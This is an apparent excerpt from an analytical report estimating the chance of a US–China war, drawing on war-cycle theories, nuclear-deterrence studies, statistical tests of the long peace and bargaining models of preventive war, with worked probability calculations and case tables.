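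The shorter list does not help show that great wars follow a timetable. Its two gaps are 174 and 122 years, and a single war placed at random between 1618 and 1914 would leave both gaps at least 122 years long about 18% of the time.

Levy's longer list is a better test of whether large wars in general come at regular intervals. The standard deviation of the gaps between wars would be close to zero if they were evenly spaced, and about as large as the average gap if they came at random. Levy's gaps average 39 years with a standard deviation of 34, which is close to random. Ten wars are too few to rule out a weak regular pattern, but there is no sign of a strong one.

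### Beck's critique and the replies

In "The Illusion of Cycles in International Relations" (1991), the political scientist Nathaniel Beck argued that researchers were using methods that would show cycles in almost any data. Any series that fluctuates around a stable average will sometimes be above it and sometimes below, so anyone can divide it into upswings and downswings.

Chance alone can easily produce what looks like a century-long cycle of war. If we toss a fair coin once for each 25-year period since 1500, counting heads as a violent period and tails as a quiet one, runs of the same result last two tosses on average, or 50 years. A violent run followed by a quiet one therefore takes a century on average, even though past tosses don't affect the next one.

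Beck used spectral analysis, which measures how much of a series' variation repeats at each period. A real 50-year cycle should produce a clear peak at 50 years. He found no convincing evidence for the long cycles others had reported.

Goldstein answered in the same journal with "The Possibility of Cycles in International Relations" (1991). He argued that his cycles are repeating sequences of phases, and that the phases can vary in length. A test for a fixed period therefore does not test his claim. His 1988 book had already taken this view. Another of its chapters, *The War/Hegemony Debate 1*, calls the statistical search for periodicity in war data a "self-proclaimed dead-end". Rasler and Thompson likewise object that nobody really argues for strict periodicity.

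The reply is a fair defence of the theory, since autumn can follow summer even if the length of summer varies. But it makes the theory much less useful for forecasting, because if a phase can last 20 years or 40, knowing the order of the phases does not show whether a war is due in 2027 or 2047. Some later researchers have softened their language for similar reasons. After citing Beck and a later critic, *War Cycles* prefers the terms "tendencies" or "waves", although it still reports several overlapping rhythms in the data.

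The proposed mechanism has more support than the dates. Rasler and Thompson found that growth in leading industries preceded naval strength in British and American data from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But they tested warfare and preparations for it in general, not the outbreak of global wars.

### How much to add to the yearly rate

A forecaster who fully believed in Modelski's cycle would put the chance of a great war beginning in the ten years after 2026 at about 50%. The average gap between such wars is 105 years, which put the next one in 2019, so by this theory it is already late. The estimate also accounts for how much the past gaps varied. If such wars arrived at random, once every 105 years on average, the chance would be only 9%.

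Few people have reason to believe in it so firmly. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 2% belief that a century-long cycle of war is real. If even spacing is certain under a real cycle and has a 30% chance without one, the pattern raises that belief to about 6%. If other evidence gives a ten-year war risk of 10% (a number for illustration), the combined figure is

0.94 × 10% + 0.06 × 50% ≈ 12%

Even this is too high for a US–China forecast. It assumes that American and Chinese forces would fight each other in every global war and that Modelski's decision phase must be violent. It also counts some evidence twice. The cycle theorists expect war because the leading state is declining and a challenger is rising, but rates from past rivalries or overtakings already include that effect. A forecaster who uses those rates should therefore leave the yearly rate unchanged or raise it by no more than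 about a tenth, for example from 1% to 1.1%.

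## Adjusting the rate for nuclear weapons

All 12 wars in Harvard's tally began before 1945, when no government risked losing its largest cities within an hour. If nuclear weapons have made great-power war much rarer, a rate based on those wars is too high for the United States and China.

### How second-strike capability changes the cost of war

A state has second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. Most nuclear powers seek it by putting missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, or by building more silos than an enemy could destroy. When both rivals have it, neither can disarm the other, and the side that wins the fighting may still have its cities destroyed.

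In Fearon's model, the risk of a nuclear exchange can make a settlement possible even when the two sides disagree about who would win. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 0.6, B put A's chance at 0.3, and each expected to lose 0.1 of the stakes by fighting, so no settlement satisfied both. Now suppose war also carries a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange that would cost each side 20 times the stakes. This adds 1 to each side's expected losses. A now expects 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5 from war and B expects 0.7 − 1.1 = −0.4, so each would do better by giving up everything in dispute. But each side also knows that the other would rather concede than fight, which tempts it to push harder.

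In "The Spread of Nuclear Weapons" (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make even foolish leaders cautious, because anyone can see without precise calculation that a nuclear war would be ruinous. He later wrote that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states approaches zero. In "The Long Peace" (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave nuclear deterrence much of the credit for the absence of war between the superpowers, but he also credited other causes, including the simplicity of a world with two main powers and the satellites that let each watch the other's forces.

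Avey (2023) reviews several recent books that dispute this view. In one of them, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear powers kept competing for military advantage because they never trusted a stalemate to last.

### Other explanations of the peace

John Mueller, a political scientist, argued in "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons" (1988) that the superpowers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons. Both had come out of the Second World War with most of what they wanted, and both remembered how destructive it had been. He compared nuclear war to a fall from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a fall from the fifth. The first is worse, but few people would choose either. He also thought war among rich countries was going out of fashion, as duelling had. The obvious objection is that the First World War was also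 horrifying and did not prevent the second.

Trade also gives countries a reason to avoid war, since war would interrupt it, but its effect seems too small to explain decades of peace. John Oneal, Bruce Russett and Michael Berbaum, in "Causes of Peace" (2003), found that moving from very low to very high economic interdependence cut the risk of a deadly dispute by 32%. "Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?" ran a similar study on wars instead of lesser disputes and found no significant effect. Europe's great powers also traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

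Democracies rarely fight each other, which helps explain the peace between France and Germany. But this can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight, and it offers no protection against a war between the United States and China. American dominance explains the peace after 1991 better than the peace during the Cold War, when Soviet forces in Europe were so strong that NATO doubted it could stop them without nuclear weapons.

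How far a forecaster can project the peace forward depends on which of these explanations is right. China has already eroded American dominance in the western Pacific, and few people who lived through the Second World War as adults are still alive, but nuclear weapons remain. The peace is therefore more likely to last if nuclear weapons caused most of it than if the other conditions did.

### Tests for a change in the rate

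The peace could also be luck. Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) tested this with COW's 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. Clauset defined "large" wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories in which the rules that produce wars never changed. Each simulation kept the real start dates and drew each war's size at random from the actual sizes.

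The later chapter *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* found that 62% of simulated histories contained a period at least as quiet as the one since 1940. The current pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to be statistically significant. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

The 62% is the chance of finding such a quiet period anywhere in the record. The nuclear explanation concerns one period fixed in advance, which is less likely to be that quiet by chance. At a constant rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, a given 64-year period would average 8.5 of them and have five or fewer about 15% of the time. A 15% chance is not strong evidence that the rate changed, but it is more suggestive than 62%.

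Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) measured how readily states use force by counting disputes in which both sides used it, relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. An algorithm then searched for years when this rate shifted by more than chance would explain. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1816 except the world wars, and the rate dropped around its end. Braumoeller found no change in how deadly wars become once they start. His baseline is questionable because the Correlates of War (COW) data list only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, and Europe had just begun an unusually peaceful few decades. The early data omit wars among the many peoples outside that list.

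In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, including civil wars and mass killings by governments. They used extreme value theory, a set of methods for estimating the risk of events larger than any yet observed. Conflicts that killed more than five million people were 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously. They concluded that 60 years without such a conflict is too short a period to show that the risk has fallen, and that the data provide no evidence for or against a change.

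Cirillo goes further in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, and overstates the case by claiming that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". If such conflicts occurred at a constant rate, 93 years apart on average, the chance of 60 years without one would be about 52%. If some new condition had made them impossible, the chance would be 100%. The 60 quiet years are therefore weak evidence for such a condition, favouring it over a constant rate by about two to one.

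*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion from Clauset with almost the same data, COW's 95 wars from 1816 to 2007. Its method compares wars of all sizes, not only the largest, before and after each possible break, and estimates how uncertain the date is. The study found that wars had become less deadly and that 1950 was the most likely turning point. An earlier version, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, put the turning point at 1965. Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

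*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) also found a change around 1950, and another around 1910. The change around 1950 fits the nuclear explanation, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but it fits Mueller's explanation just as well.

None of these tests isolates the rate a forecaster needs, which is how often great-power wars begin. Cirillo and Taleb include civil wars, the Oslo team measures how deadly wars are rather than how often they begin, and Clauset's large wars include some that were not between great powers, such as the Iran–Iraq War. Great-power wars are such a small fraction of the wars studied that they could have become far rarer without any of these methods detecting it.

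### What 81 quiet years are worth

Forecasters can instead compare two rates for great-power wars directly. Suppose the old rate was 2% a year, or two a century, which Braumoeller took as the historical average. Suppose the rate since 1945, if something did change, is 0.5%. The chance of 81 years without a great-power war is then

0.98<sup>81</sup> ≈ 19% if nothing changed, and 0.995<sup>81</sup> ≈ 67% if the rate fell.

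A forecaster who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 67 ÷ (67 + 19), or about 77%. Weighting the rates by these probabilities gives 0.77 × 0.5% + 0.23 × 2%, or about 0.84% a year.

This calculation assumes the Korean War was not a great-power war, which depends on whether China was a great power in 1950. If it was, there has been one great-power war in 81 years. The probability of exactly one is 81 × *h* × (1 − *h*)<sup>80</sup>, which is 32% at the old rate and 27% at the new one. Counting Korea therefore makes the old rate slightly more likely than the new one and raises the blended rate to about 1.3%.

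Levy's list has five great-power wars in the nineteenth century, so the table also tries an old rate of 5%.

| Old rate | Korea counted? | Chance of the record at the old rate | Chance at 0.5% | Weight on 0.5% | Blended rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | 19% | 67% | 77% | 0.84% |
| 2% | Yes | 32% | 27% | 46% | 1.3% |
| 5% | No | 1.6% | 67% | 98% | 0.60% |
| 5% | Yes | 6.7% | 27% | 80% | 1.4% |

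If the Korean War doesn't count as a great-power war, a higher pre-nuclear rate of war leads to a lower estimate of future risk, because the absence of great-power war since 1945 is then much harder to attribute to luck. Whether Korea counts affects the estimate more than the choice between the two pre-nuclear rates. But the Korean War provides little evidence about mutual deterrence, since China had no nuclear weapons until 1964.

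We also can't tell from the record how low the new rate is. If it is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, and the old rate is 2%, the blended rate falls to about 0.43%.

All these figures are for war between any two great powers, not just the United States and China. For a single pair, it is better to count the years when two nuclear-armed great powers were hostile to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union provide 40 such years (1949–89), the Soviet Union and China 25 (1964–89), the United States and China 24 (1964–72 and since 2010), and the United States and Russia 12 (since 2014). In these roughly 100 years, no pair fought a war that killed 1,000 soldiers.

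At the Harvard list's rate of about 2.5% a year, the chance of such a record is 8%. At the 0.47% a year that Siverson and Ward's data give for an average pair of major powers, the chance is 62%. If the two rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, the record raises the probability of the lower rate to 89%. Averaging the rates with these weights gives about 0.7% a year, which implies a 7% chance of war within ten years and a 15% chance within 25.

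The dates are disputable, and the pairs were not independent, because American and Soviet leaders each worried about what China would do. China also had no missile that could reach the American mainland until the early 1980s. Despite these problems, applying the full Harvard rate to two nuclear-armed rivals is hard to defend.

### Near misses

A count of wars records 1962 as a peaceful year, despite the Cuban missile crisis that October. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. American officials who were considering an invasion of Cuba did not know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons. American ships also dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo.

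One way to include a near miss is to count it as a fraction of a war. If Kennedy was right that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in war, it counts as a third to half of a war, or 0.4–0.6% a year when spread over 81 years. The crisis therefore barely changes an estimate of 0.84% a year, but it is evidence against a very low one. A rate of 0.1% a year implies only an 8% chance of war over the whole period, which is hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance in two weeks of 1962.

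But Kennedy may have been wrong. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later judged that the risk of nuclear war was much smaller. Both leaders also made concessions because they feared escalation, as Waltz would expect, and they set up a hotline the following year. A forecaster who adds near misses to the rate should also ask how many of them ended peacefully because of nuclear weapons.

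### Studies of nuclear-armed pairs

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) used data on pairs of states to test whether nuclear weapons prevent war. He found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that war and disputes short of war are more likely when only one does.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2013) re-ran an earlier analysis that implied two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. They traced this figure to a computational error. A number that large should have raised suspicion anyway, because standard regressions can produce absurd ratios when one group contains almost no wars. With a more suitable method, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly more or less likely to go to war than pairs without nuclear weapons.

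Nuclear-armed states have reasons besides their nuclear weapons not to fight, such as the damage a conventional war between great powers would do and the distance between most of them. Both reasons apply to the United States and China. As long as those reasons persist, a forecaster can use the peace among past nuclear rivals to estimate the risk of a US–China war without working out how much of that peace nuclear weapons caused.

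A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) covers 1954–2010 and includes only 44 nuclear-armed pairs, with 1,115 dyad-years between them, and 25 of those pairs had no conflict at all. If these pairs would have had a 0.1% yearly risk of war without nuclear weapons, we would expect about one war in the whole set, and no method could reliably tell whether deterrence had halved that risk. The comparison group is also poor because, like Bremer's data, it consists mostly of pairs with nothing to fight over.

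*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes this field's mixed results to researchers overlooking indirect conflicts. Such conflicts are important, but a forecast of direct US–China fighting does not cover them.

### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that the more confident two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer they may feel fighting a conventional one. This idea is called the stability–instability paradox. Robert Powell later modeled a challenger's choice of how much conventional force to use, where more force improves its chance of winning but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. In this model, a weaker state that cares more about the issue can start a small fight because its stronger opponent is afraid to respond with full force.

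Three conflicts are the main evidence on direct fighting between nuclear-armed states:

- **China and the Soviet Union, 1969.** Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River in March, and further clashes followed. Estimates of the dead range from dozens to several hundred. Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites, and the two governments opened talks that autumn. China's arsenal was then small and vulnerable, so this was not a case of secure forces on both sides.
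- **India and Pakistan, 1999.** Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. India drove most of them out but kept its own forces on its side of the line. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program.
- **India and Pakistan, 2025.** Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir in April. In May, India fired missiles into Pakistan, and the two countries attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones before a ceasefire after four days. The dead numbered far fewer than 1,000.

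War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, written before 2025, counts only the first two as cases of fighting between the forces of nuclear-armed states. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits deterrence with preventing full-scale war in South Asia since 1998, but notes that India used more force in each crisis from 2016 to 2025. A nuclear-armed state may therefore use a level of force that it avoided in an earlier crisis.

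Even India's restraint at Kargil is hard to interpret. Bailo and Goldsmith contrast two scholars' explanations of it. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion could not have restrained an angry public before an election, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have done so.

Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox using synthetic control. For each nuclear-armed pair, they built a comparison pair by combining other rivals whose earlier conflicts followed a similar pattern, then compared the two after both members of the real pair had the bomb. The comparison for India and Pakistan was 57% Egypt–Israel and 32% Greece–Turkey, with two other pairs making up the rest. Conflict between India and Pakistan jumped well above the comparison level after 1990. Conflict did not jump in this way between China and India,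 or between North Korea and the United States, though the North Korean data covered only four years. One case in three is little support for a general rule, and researchers developed the theory partly with India and Pakistan in mind.

The paradox matters here because the forecast counts any US–China war with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A naval war near Taiwan could cause that many deaths without either country striking the other's homeland, and each government might expect beforehand to keep the fighting limited. Nuclear weapons therefore justify a larger reduction in the chance of a world war than in the chance of a war on the scale of Kargil. Adding India and Pakistan's 28 years since the 1998 tests to the 100 years of great-power hostility gives a record of one war in about 128 years, or 0.8% a year.

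Limited wars may also be more intense than the term suggests. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models the risk of accidental nuclear use during a war and finds that the nuclear era should be more peaceful, but that its conflicts may be more aggressive and decisive. A long war leaves more time for an accident, which gives each side a reason to win quickly.

### China's arsenal and mutual vulnerability

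The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads. In its 2022 report, it put the number above 400. In December 2025, it reported a total in the low 600s for 2024 and slower production than in previous years, but kept its projection for 2030.

Deterrence depends on how many Chinese warheads could reach the United States after an American first strike. In the early 2000s, China had about 20 missiles with enough range. If a first strike had destroyed 90% of them (an assumption for illustration), two would have survived, and American missile defences might have stopped both. If 300 of China's warheads could reach the United States today, the same strike would leave 30. The United States has 44 interceptors designed for long-range missiles. Firing four at each incoming warhead would stop at most 11, so at least 19 would get through.

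The two countries are therefore mutually vulnerable, although the American arsenal is several times larger and American governments have avoided formally accepting this. Lieber and Press would answer that better sensors and more accurate weapons could make the surviving share much smaller than 10%, and AI might add to that danger.

A more secure Chinese arsenal makes an all-out war less attractive to either side, but it could make a limited one more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) models this link and finds that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically lowers the probability of conventional war, because both sides fear it would escalate to nuclear war. As China's forces become harder to destroy, that fear should weaken. Beijing might also take American nuclear threats over Taiwan less seriously than it did in the 1950s, when China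 had no way to retaliate. The growth of China's arsenal therefore does not justify lowering the estimated rate of US–China war any further.

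## Working out when a fast power shift leads to war

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that many standard explanations of war don't show why governments fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. For example, a declining state's expectation that it will be weaker later doesn't fully explain why it attacks. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions, and a complete explanation must also show why those concessions would fail.

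### Hidden information and unreliable promises

Fearon's two main explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem, have different implications when governments learn more about each other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan's army was better than most Russian officials believed. Japanese leaders couldn't correct this belief just by saying so, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. If the Russians had learned the truth, they would have had reason to offer Japan more.

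Better information doesn't solve a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses the example of Britain in the late 1930s. British leaders were unsure at first how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly to find out. As they became surer, they moved towards war. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler.

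The crisis channels that Xi asked for in September can therefore reduce misunderstandings between the United States and China, but they can't guarantee how either country would behave after becoming much stronger.

A declining state can have a motive for preventive war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In Fearon's account, it fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Austrian and German leaders in 1914 expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, even if it never attacked them. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made the German government much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself.

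### The condition for a preventive attack

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. If the declining state fights now, it expects a share *p* in this and every later period. If it waits one period, the share it could expect from fighting drops to *q* and stays there. War costs it *c* per period, and it values a benefit next period at *d* times the same benefit today. Fighting now is then worth

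(*p* − *c*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive now is the whole stake, 1. From the next period on, the rising state only has to offer enough to prevent a war, which is *q* − *c*, or nothing if *q* is smaller than *c*. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *d* × max(*q* − *c*, 0)/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both values by 1 − *d* shows that the declining state attacks when

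*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(*q* − *c*, 0)

Let *p* be 0.6, *c* be 0.2 and *d* be 0.9. The left side is then 0.4, which is greater than the right side whenever *q* is below about 0.53. If *q* is 0.3, the right side is 0.19, so even handing over the whole stake today can't make up for the weaker bargaining position later.

If the same fall of 0.3 happens in ten steps of 0.03, *q* is 0.57 at the first step and the right side is about 0.43, so the declining state would rather accept a good offer than fight. The same is true at each later step. If war lowers the state's payoff by 0.6 per period, fighting is worth nothing even at the start, so the state never attacks, however far its strength is about to fall.

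The formula does not depend on whether one state overtakes the other. A state whose expected share is about to drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would attack even though it would remain much the stronger side, while a state slipping from 0.51 to 0.49 would not, despite being overtaken. This supports Kim and Morrow's doubts about whether the moment of overtaking matters.

GDP gives a rough idea of how fast power has shifted between the United States and China. At market exchange rates, the American share of the two countries' combined output was about 61% in 2024, close to the 0.6 in the example. That share had fallen by about one percentage point a year on average since 1990. If each period is a year, the example requires a fall of almost seven points in one year. Shares of GDP are a poor guide to who would win a war, but the difference between these two rates is large enough to suggest that ordinary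 economic growth is too slow to create this kind of danger.

That conclusion depends on how much leaders care about the future. If *d* is 0.97 instead of 0.9, a fall of about two points in a year is enough to lead to war, and the ten small steps are no longer safe. A more patient state gives more weight to its later losses, and one good year does less to compensate for them.

### What war costs and who gains from peace

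In this version of the model, the rising state makes every offer and keeps everything saved by avoiding a later war. The cost of war, *c*, therefore matters little over much of its range. Doubling *c* from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the threshold for *q* only from 0.53 to 0.51, because the rising state would exploit the same high cost in the next period.

Powell's more general result holds whichever side makes the offers. He compares the shift in power over one period with the bargaining surplus, which is what is left of the stake after subtracting what each side could get by fighting. If the shift is larger than the surplus, the rising state would later want to break any promise that could prevent war.

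In the example, the declining state needs a future share of at least a third to stay at peace. If war would also cost the rising state 0.2 per period, any later share for the declining state between *q* − 0.2 and *q* + 0.2 would leave both sides better off than fighting. If the rising state gives the declining state the top of that range, war is unavoidable only when *q* is below 0.13. The table gives the value of *q* below which the declining state attacks, with *p* at 0.6, *d* at 0.9 and the same cost of war for both sides.

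| Who keeps the savings from a later peace | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | Never attacks |
| Both, equally | 0.44 | 0.33 | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| Declining state | 0.34 | 0.13 | Never attacks | Never attacks |

A declining state that can count on a fair share of the later peace will thus tolerate a much larger loss of strength. The table also helps explain why nuclear weapons might deter preventive wars. Under Powell's condition, when both states are very patient, war must follow if the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the stake that survives a war, is larger than the fraction that war destroys. A sudden fall of more than 0.25 is enough if war destroys 20% of the stake, but no fall is large enough if war destroys half. A nuclear war would destroy far more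 than half, but a government that expected a short naval war might put the figure much lower.

Powell shows that two other dangers work in the same way. If attacking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, so it loses power by waiting. Some territory also makes its holder stronger, so conceding it invites further demands. Taiwan may be such territory, since Chinese submarines based there would have easier access to the deep Pacific.

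The model also assumes that the winner of a war keeps the stake forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting solves a commitment problem when both states survive. Neither the United States nor China could conquer the other. Even a badly defeated China would keep most of its people and factories, so a preventive war would gain the United States less than the formula implies.

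### Bargaining over strength itself

Rising states can also limit their own strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this option to a model much like Fearon's and proves that war then never occurs, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. In the example, the rising state could scrap or delay enough weapons to leave its rival a later share of 0.54 instead of 0.3. It would give up four-fifths of its gain in strength but still average about 0.6 of the stake per period, compared with 0.2 from fighting.

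States have made such deals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was on course to overtake Britain's, agreed to limits that required it to scrap 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to two-thirds of the strength of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

Chadefaux also explains why a deal may be impossible. Some capabilities come in large units, such as a first nuclear weapon, so a state can't give up just enough of them. Others are also valuable in peacetime. His example is that China might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. That growth also pays for hospitals and pensions, so limits on particular weapons are more realistic than limits on growth.

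Bargaining can also fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does, because it won't make large concessions now for later gains. Chadefaux suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones. If so, a rising autocracy facing a declining democracy is the safer combination, but he warns that nobody can observe patience directly.

In his model, adding a third state can make war possible again. China, for example, can't cut its nuclear missiles to reassure the United States without also weakening itself against India. But an ally whose support kept the declining state's later share at 0.54 would remove the motive for war, just as disarmament would. The danger is that a new alliance can itself be a sudden power shift against the rising state.

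### When a rival might be arming in secret

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes rather than economic growth. A government can anticipate how rivals will react to such a programme, so it has no reason to start one that they would see and attack before it was finished. In the paper's model, arming that everyone can see therefore never leads to war. War becomes possible when a programme might escape detection, because a government may try to finish the weapon before its rivals find out, and they may attack on suspicion.

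They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. For example, suppose a rival's finished weapon would leave a state 10 units worse off, attacking would leave it 2 units worse off, and an attack is certain to destroy any programme. Attacking is worthwhile once the chance that a programme exists passes 20%. If attacks worked only half the time, the chance would have to pass 40%. An attack launched at the 20% threshold has an 80% chance of hitting a state with no programme, compared with 60% at the 40% threshold.

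Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, apply this to the American invasion of 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme. David Lake, whose own account of the war they challenge, replied on the world politics blog The Duck of Minerva that their key innovation is the delay between starting a programme and gaining strength from it, because it gives the other side time to attack. In the same debate, Spaniel objected that Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the war, so uncertainty about his weapons can't explain it. The theory is more persuasive about why the United States was suspicious than about why it didn't wait for more inspections.

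Some of the shift in power between the United States and China is easy to see. In 2021, for example, outside analysts found China's new missile silo fields in commercial satellite images. By this argument, a visible build-up is less dangerous than a secret one of the same size. But the theory also predicts that China would not start a visible build-up if it expected the United States to attack in response, so starting one suggests that Chinese leaders considered an attack very unlikely.

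### Decisions about rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a good test because a first bomb is about as sudden a change in strength as a state can make, and governments have left records of whether they considered preventing it. The test can't be exact. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a single war is much like explaining why a coin landed on heads. Leaders' expectations at the time also matter, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, since a shift nobody foresaw can't motivate a preventive attack.

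In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered doing so, between 1941 and 2000. They found both more likely when the two states had fought before, their foreign policies diverged and the state with the programme was highly autocratic. The table below is a separate list of prominent decisions up to 2025 and excludes strikes during wars that began for other reasons.

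| Deciding state | Programme | Conditions at the time | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–49 | Soviet Union | Few American bombs, a large Soviet army in Europe | No |
| United States, 1963–64 | China | Small expected effect on the balance of power | No |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | China | Risk of a long land war, and China already had the bomb | No |
| Israel, 1981 | Iraq | One exposed reactor, Iraq already at war with Iran | Yes |
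| India, early 1980s | Pakistan | Indian reactors open to retaliation | No |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | Artillery within range of Seoul | No |
| United States, 2003 | Iraq | Expectation of a quick victory | Yes |
| Israel, 2007 | Syria | One exposed reactor | Yes |
| Israel, 2025 | Iran | Weakened air defences and allies | Yes |
| United States, 2025 | Iran | The same, after Israel's first strikes | Yes |

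American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test than attack without provocation, and China tested a month later. In the model's terms, the advisers expected *q* to be close to *p*.

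The Soviet case in 1969 is harder to interpret. In August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would respond to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The question may have been part of a real plan to attack, or a threat meant to push China into negotiations, which it helped to do. If it was a threat, it fits Fearon's account of private information better than his account of preventive war.

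Israel's raid on Iraq in June 1981 fits well with the theory's claim that a state is more likely to attack a rising rival when it expects to lose little by doing so. Israeli jets destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating, and all the jets returned. But Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, so the raid did not remove the threat permanently.

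Israel's decisions about Iran give the clearest comparison, because Israel faced much the same problem twice. Israeli leaders seriously considered an attack around 2010–12 but held back, partly because their own military and intelligence chiefs objected. In 2024, Israel badly weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which reduced the losses Israel could expect from an attack. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined in. American intelligence agencies had judged that March that Iran was not building a weapon, so the attack also fits Debs and Monteiro's argument about acting on suspicion. But Iran had also enriched far more uranium since 2012, so lower expected losses can't be the whole explanation.

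Modern Diplomacy's *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports that the location of Iran's nuclear material was still unknown after the June strikes. It adds that the uncertainty had grown even after a second campaign in March 2026 reached hardened sites that the first had missed.

### How often recognised shifts led to an attack

Five of the ten decisions in the table led to an attack. None of the three decisions about a major-power target did, compared with five of the seven others. The theory predicts this pattern if war against a major power does the attacker much more harm. However, historians know how each case ended, which can influence their judgement of how harmful an attack looked beforehand.

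The 50% figure probably overstates how often a feared power shift leads to an attack. Bombing a reactor is hard to hide, but a government that considers an attack and decides against it may keep the discussion secret for decades. Many governments may also have noticed a rival's programme and never considered force. Of the roughly 30 states that have ever explored or pursued nuclear weapons, only Iraq, Syria and Iran, about 10%, were attacked in this way outside an existing war.

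Other forms of selection work in the opposite direction. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, notes that the threat of preventive war deters states from making the investments most likely to provoke one. Chadefaux adds that states often limit their own growth or conquests without a treaty that historians could count. The most dangerous shifts may therefore be missing from the record because they never happened. If one did happen, the chance of an attack could be well above 10%.

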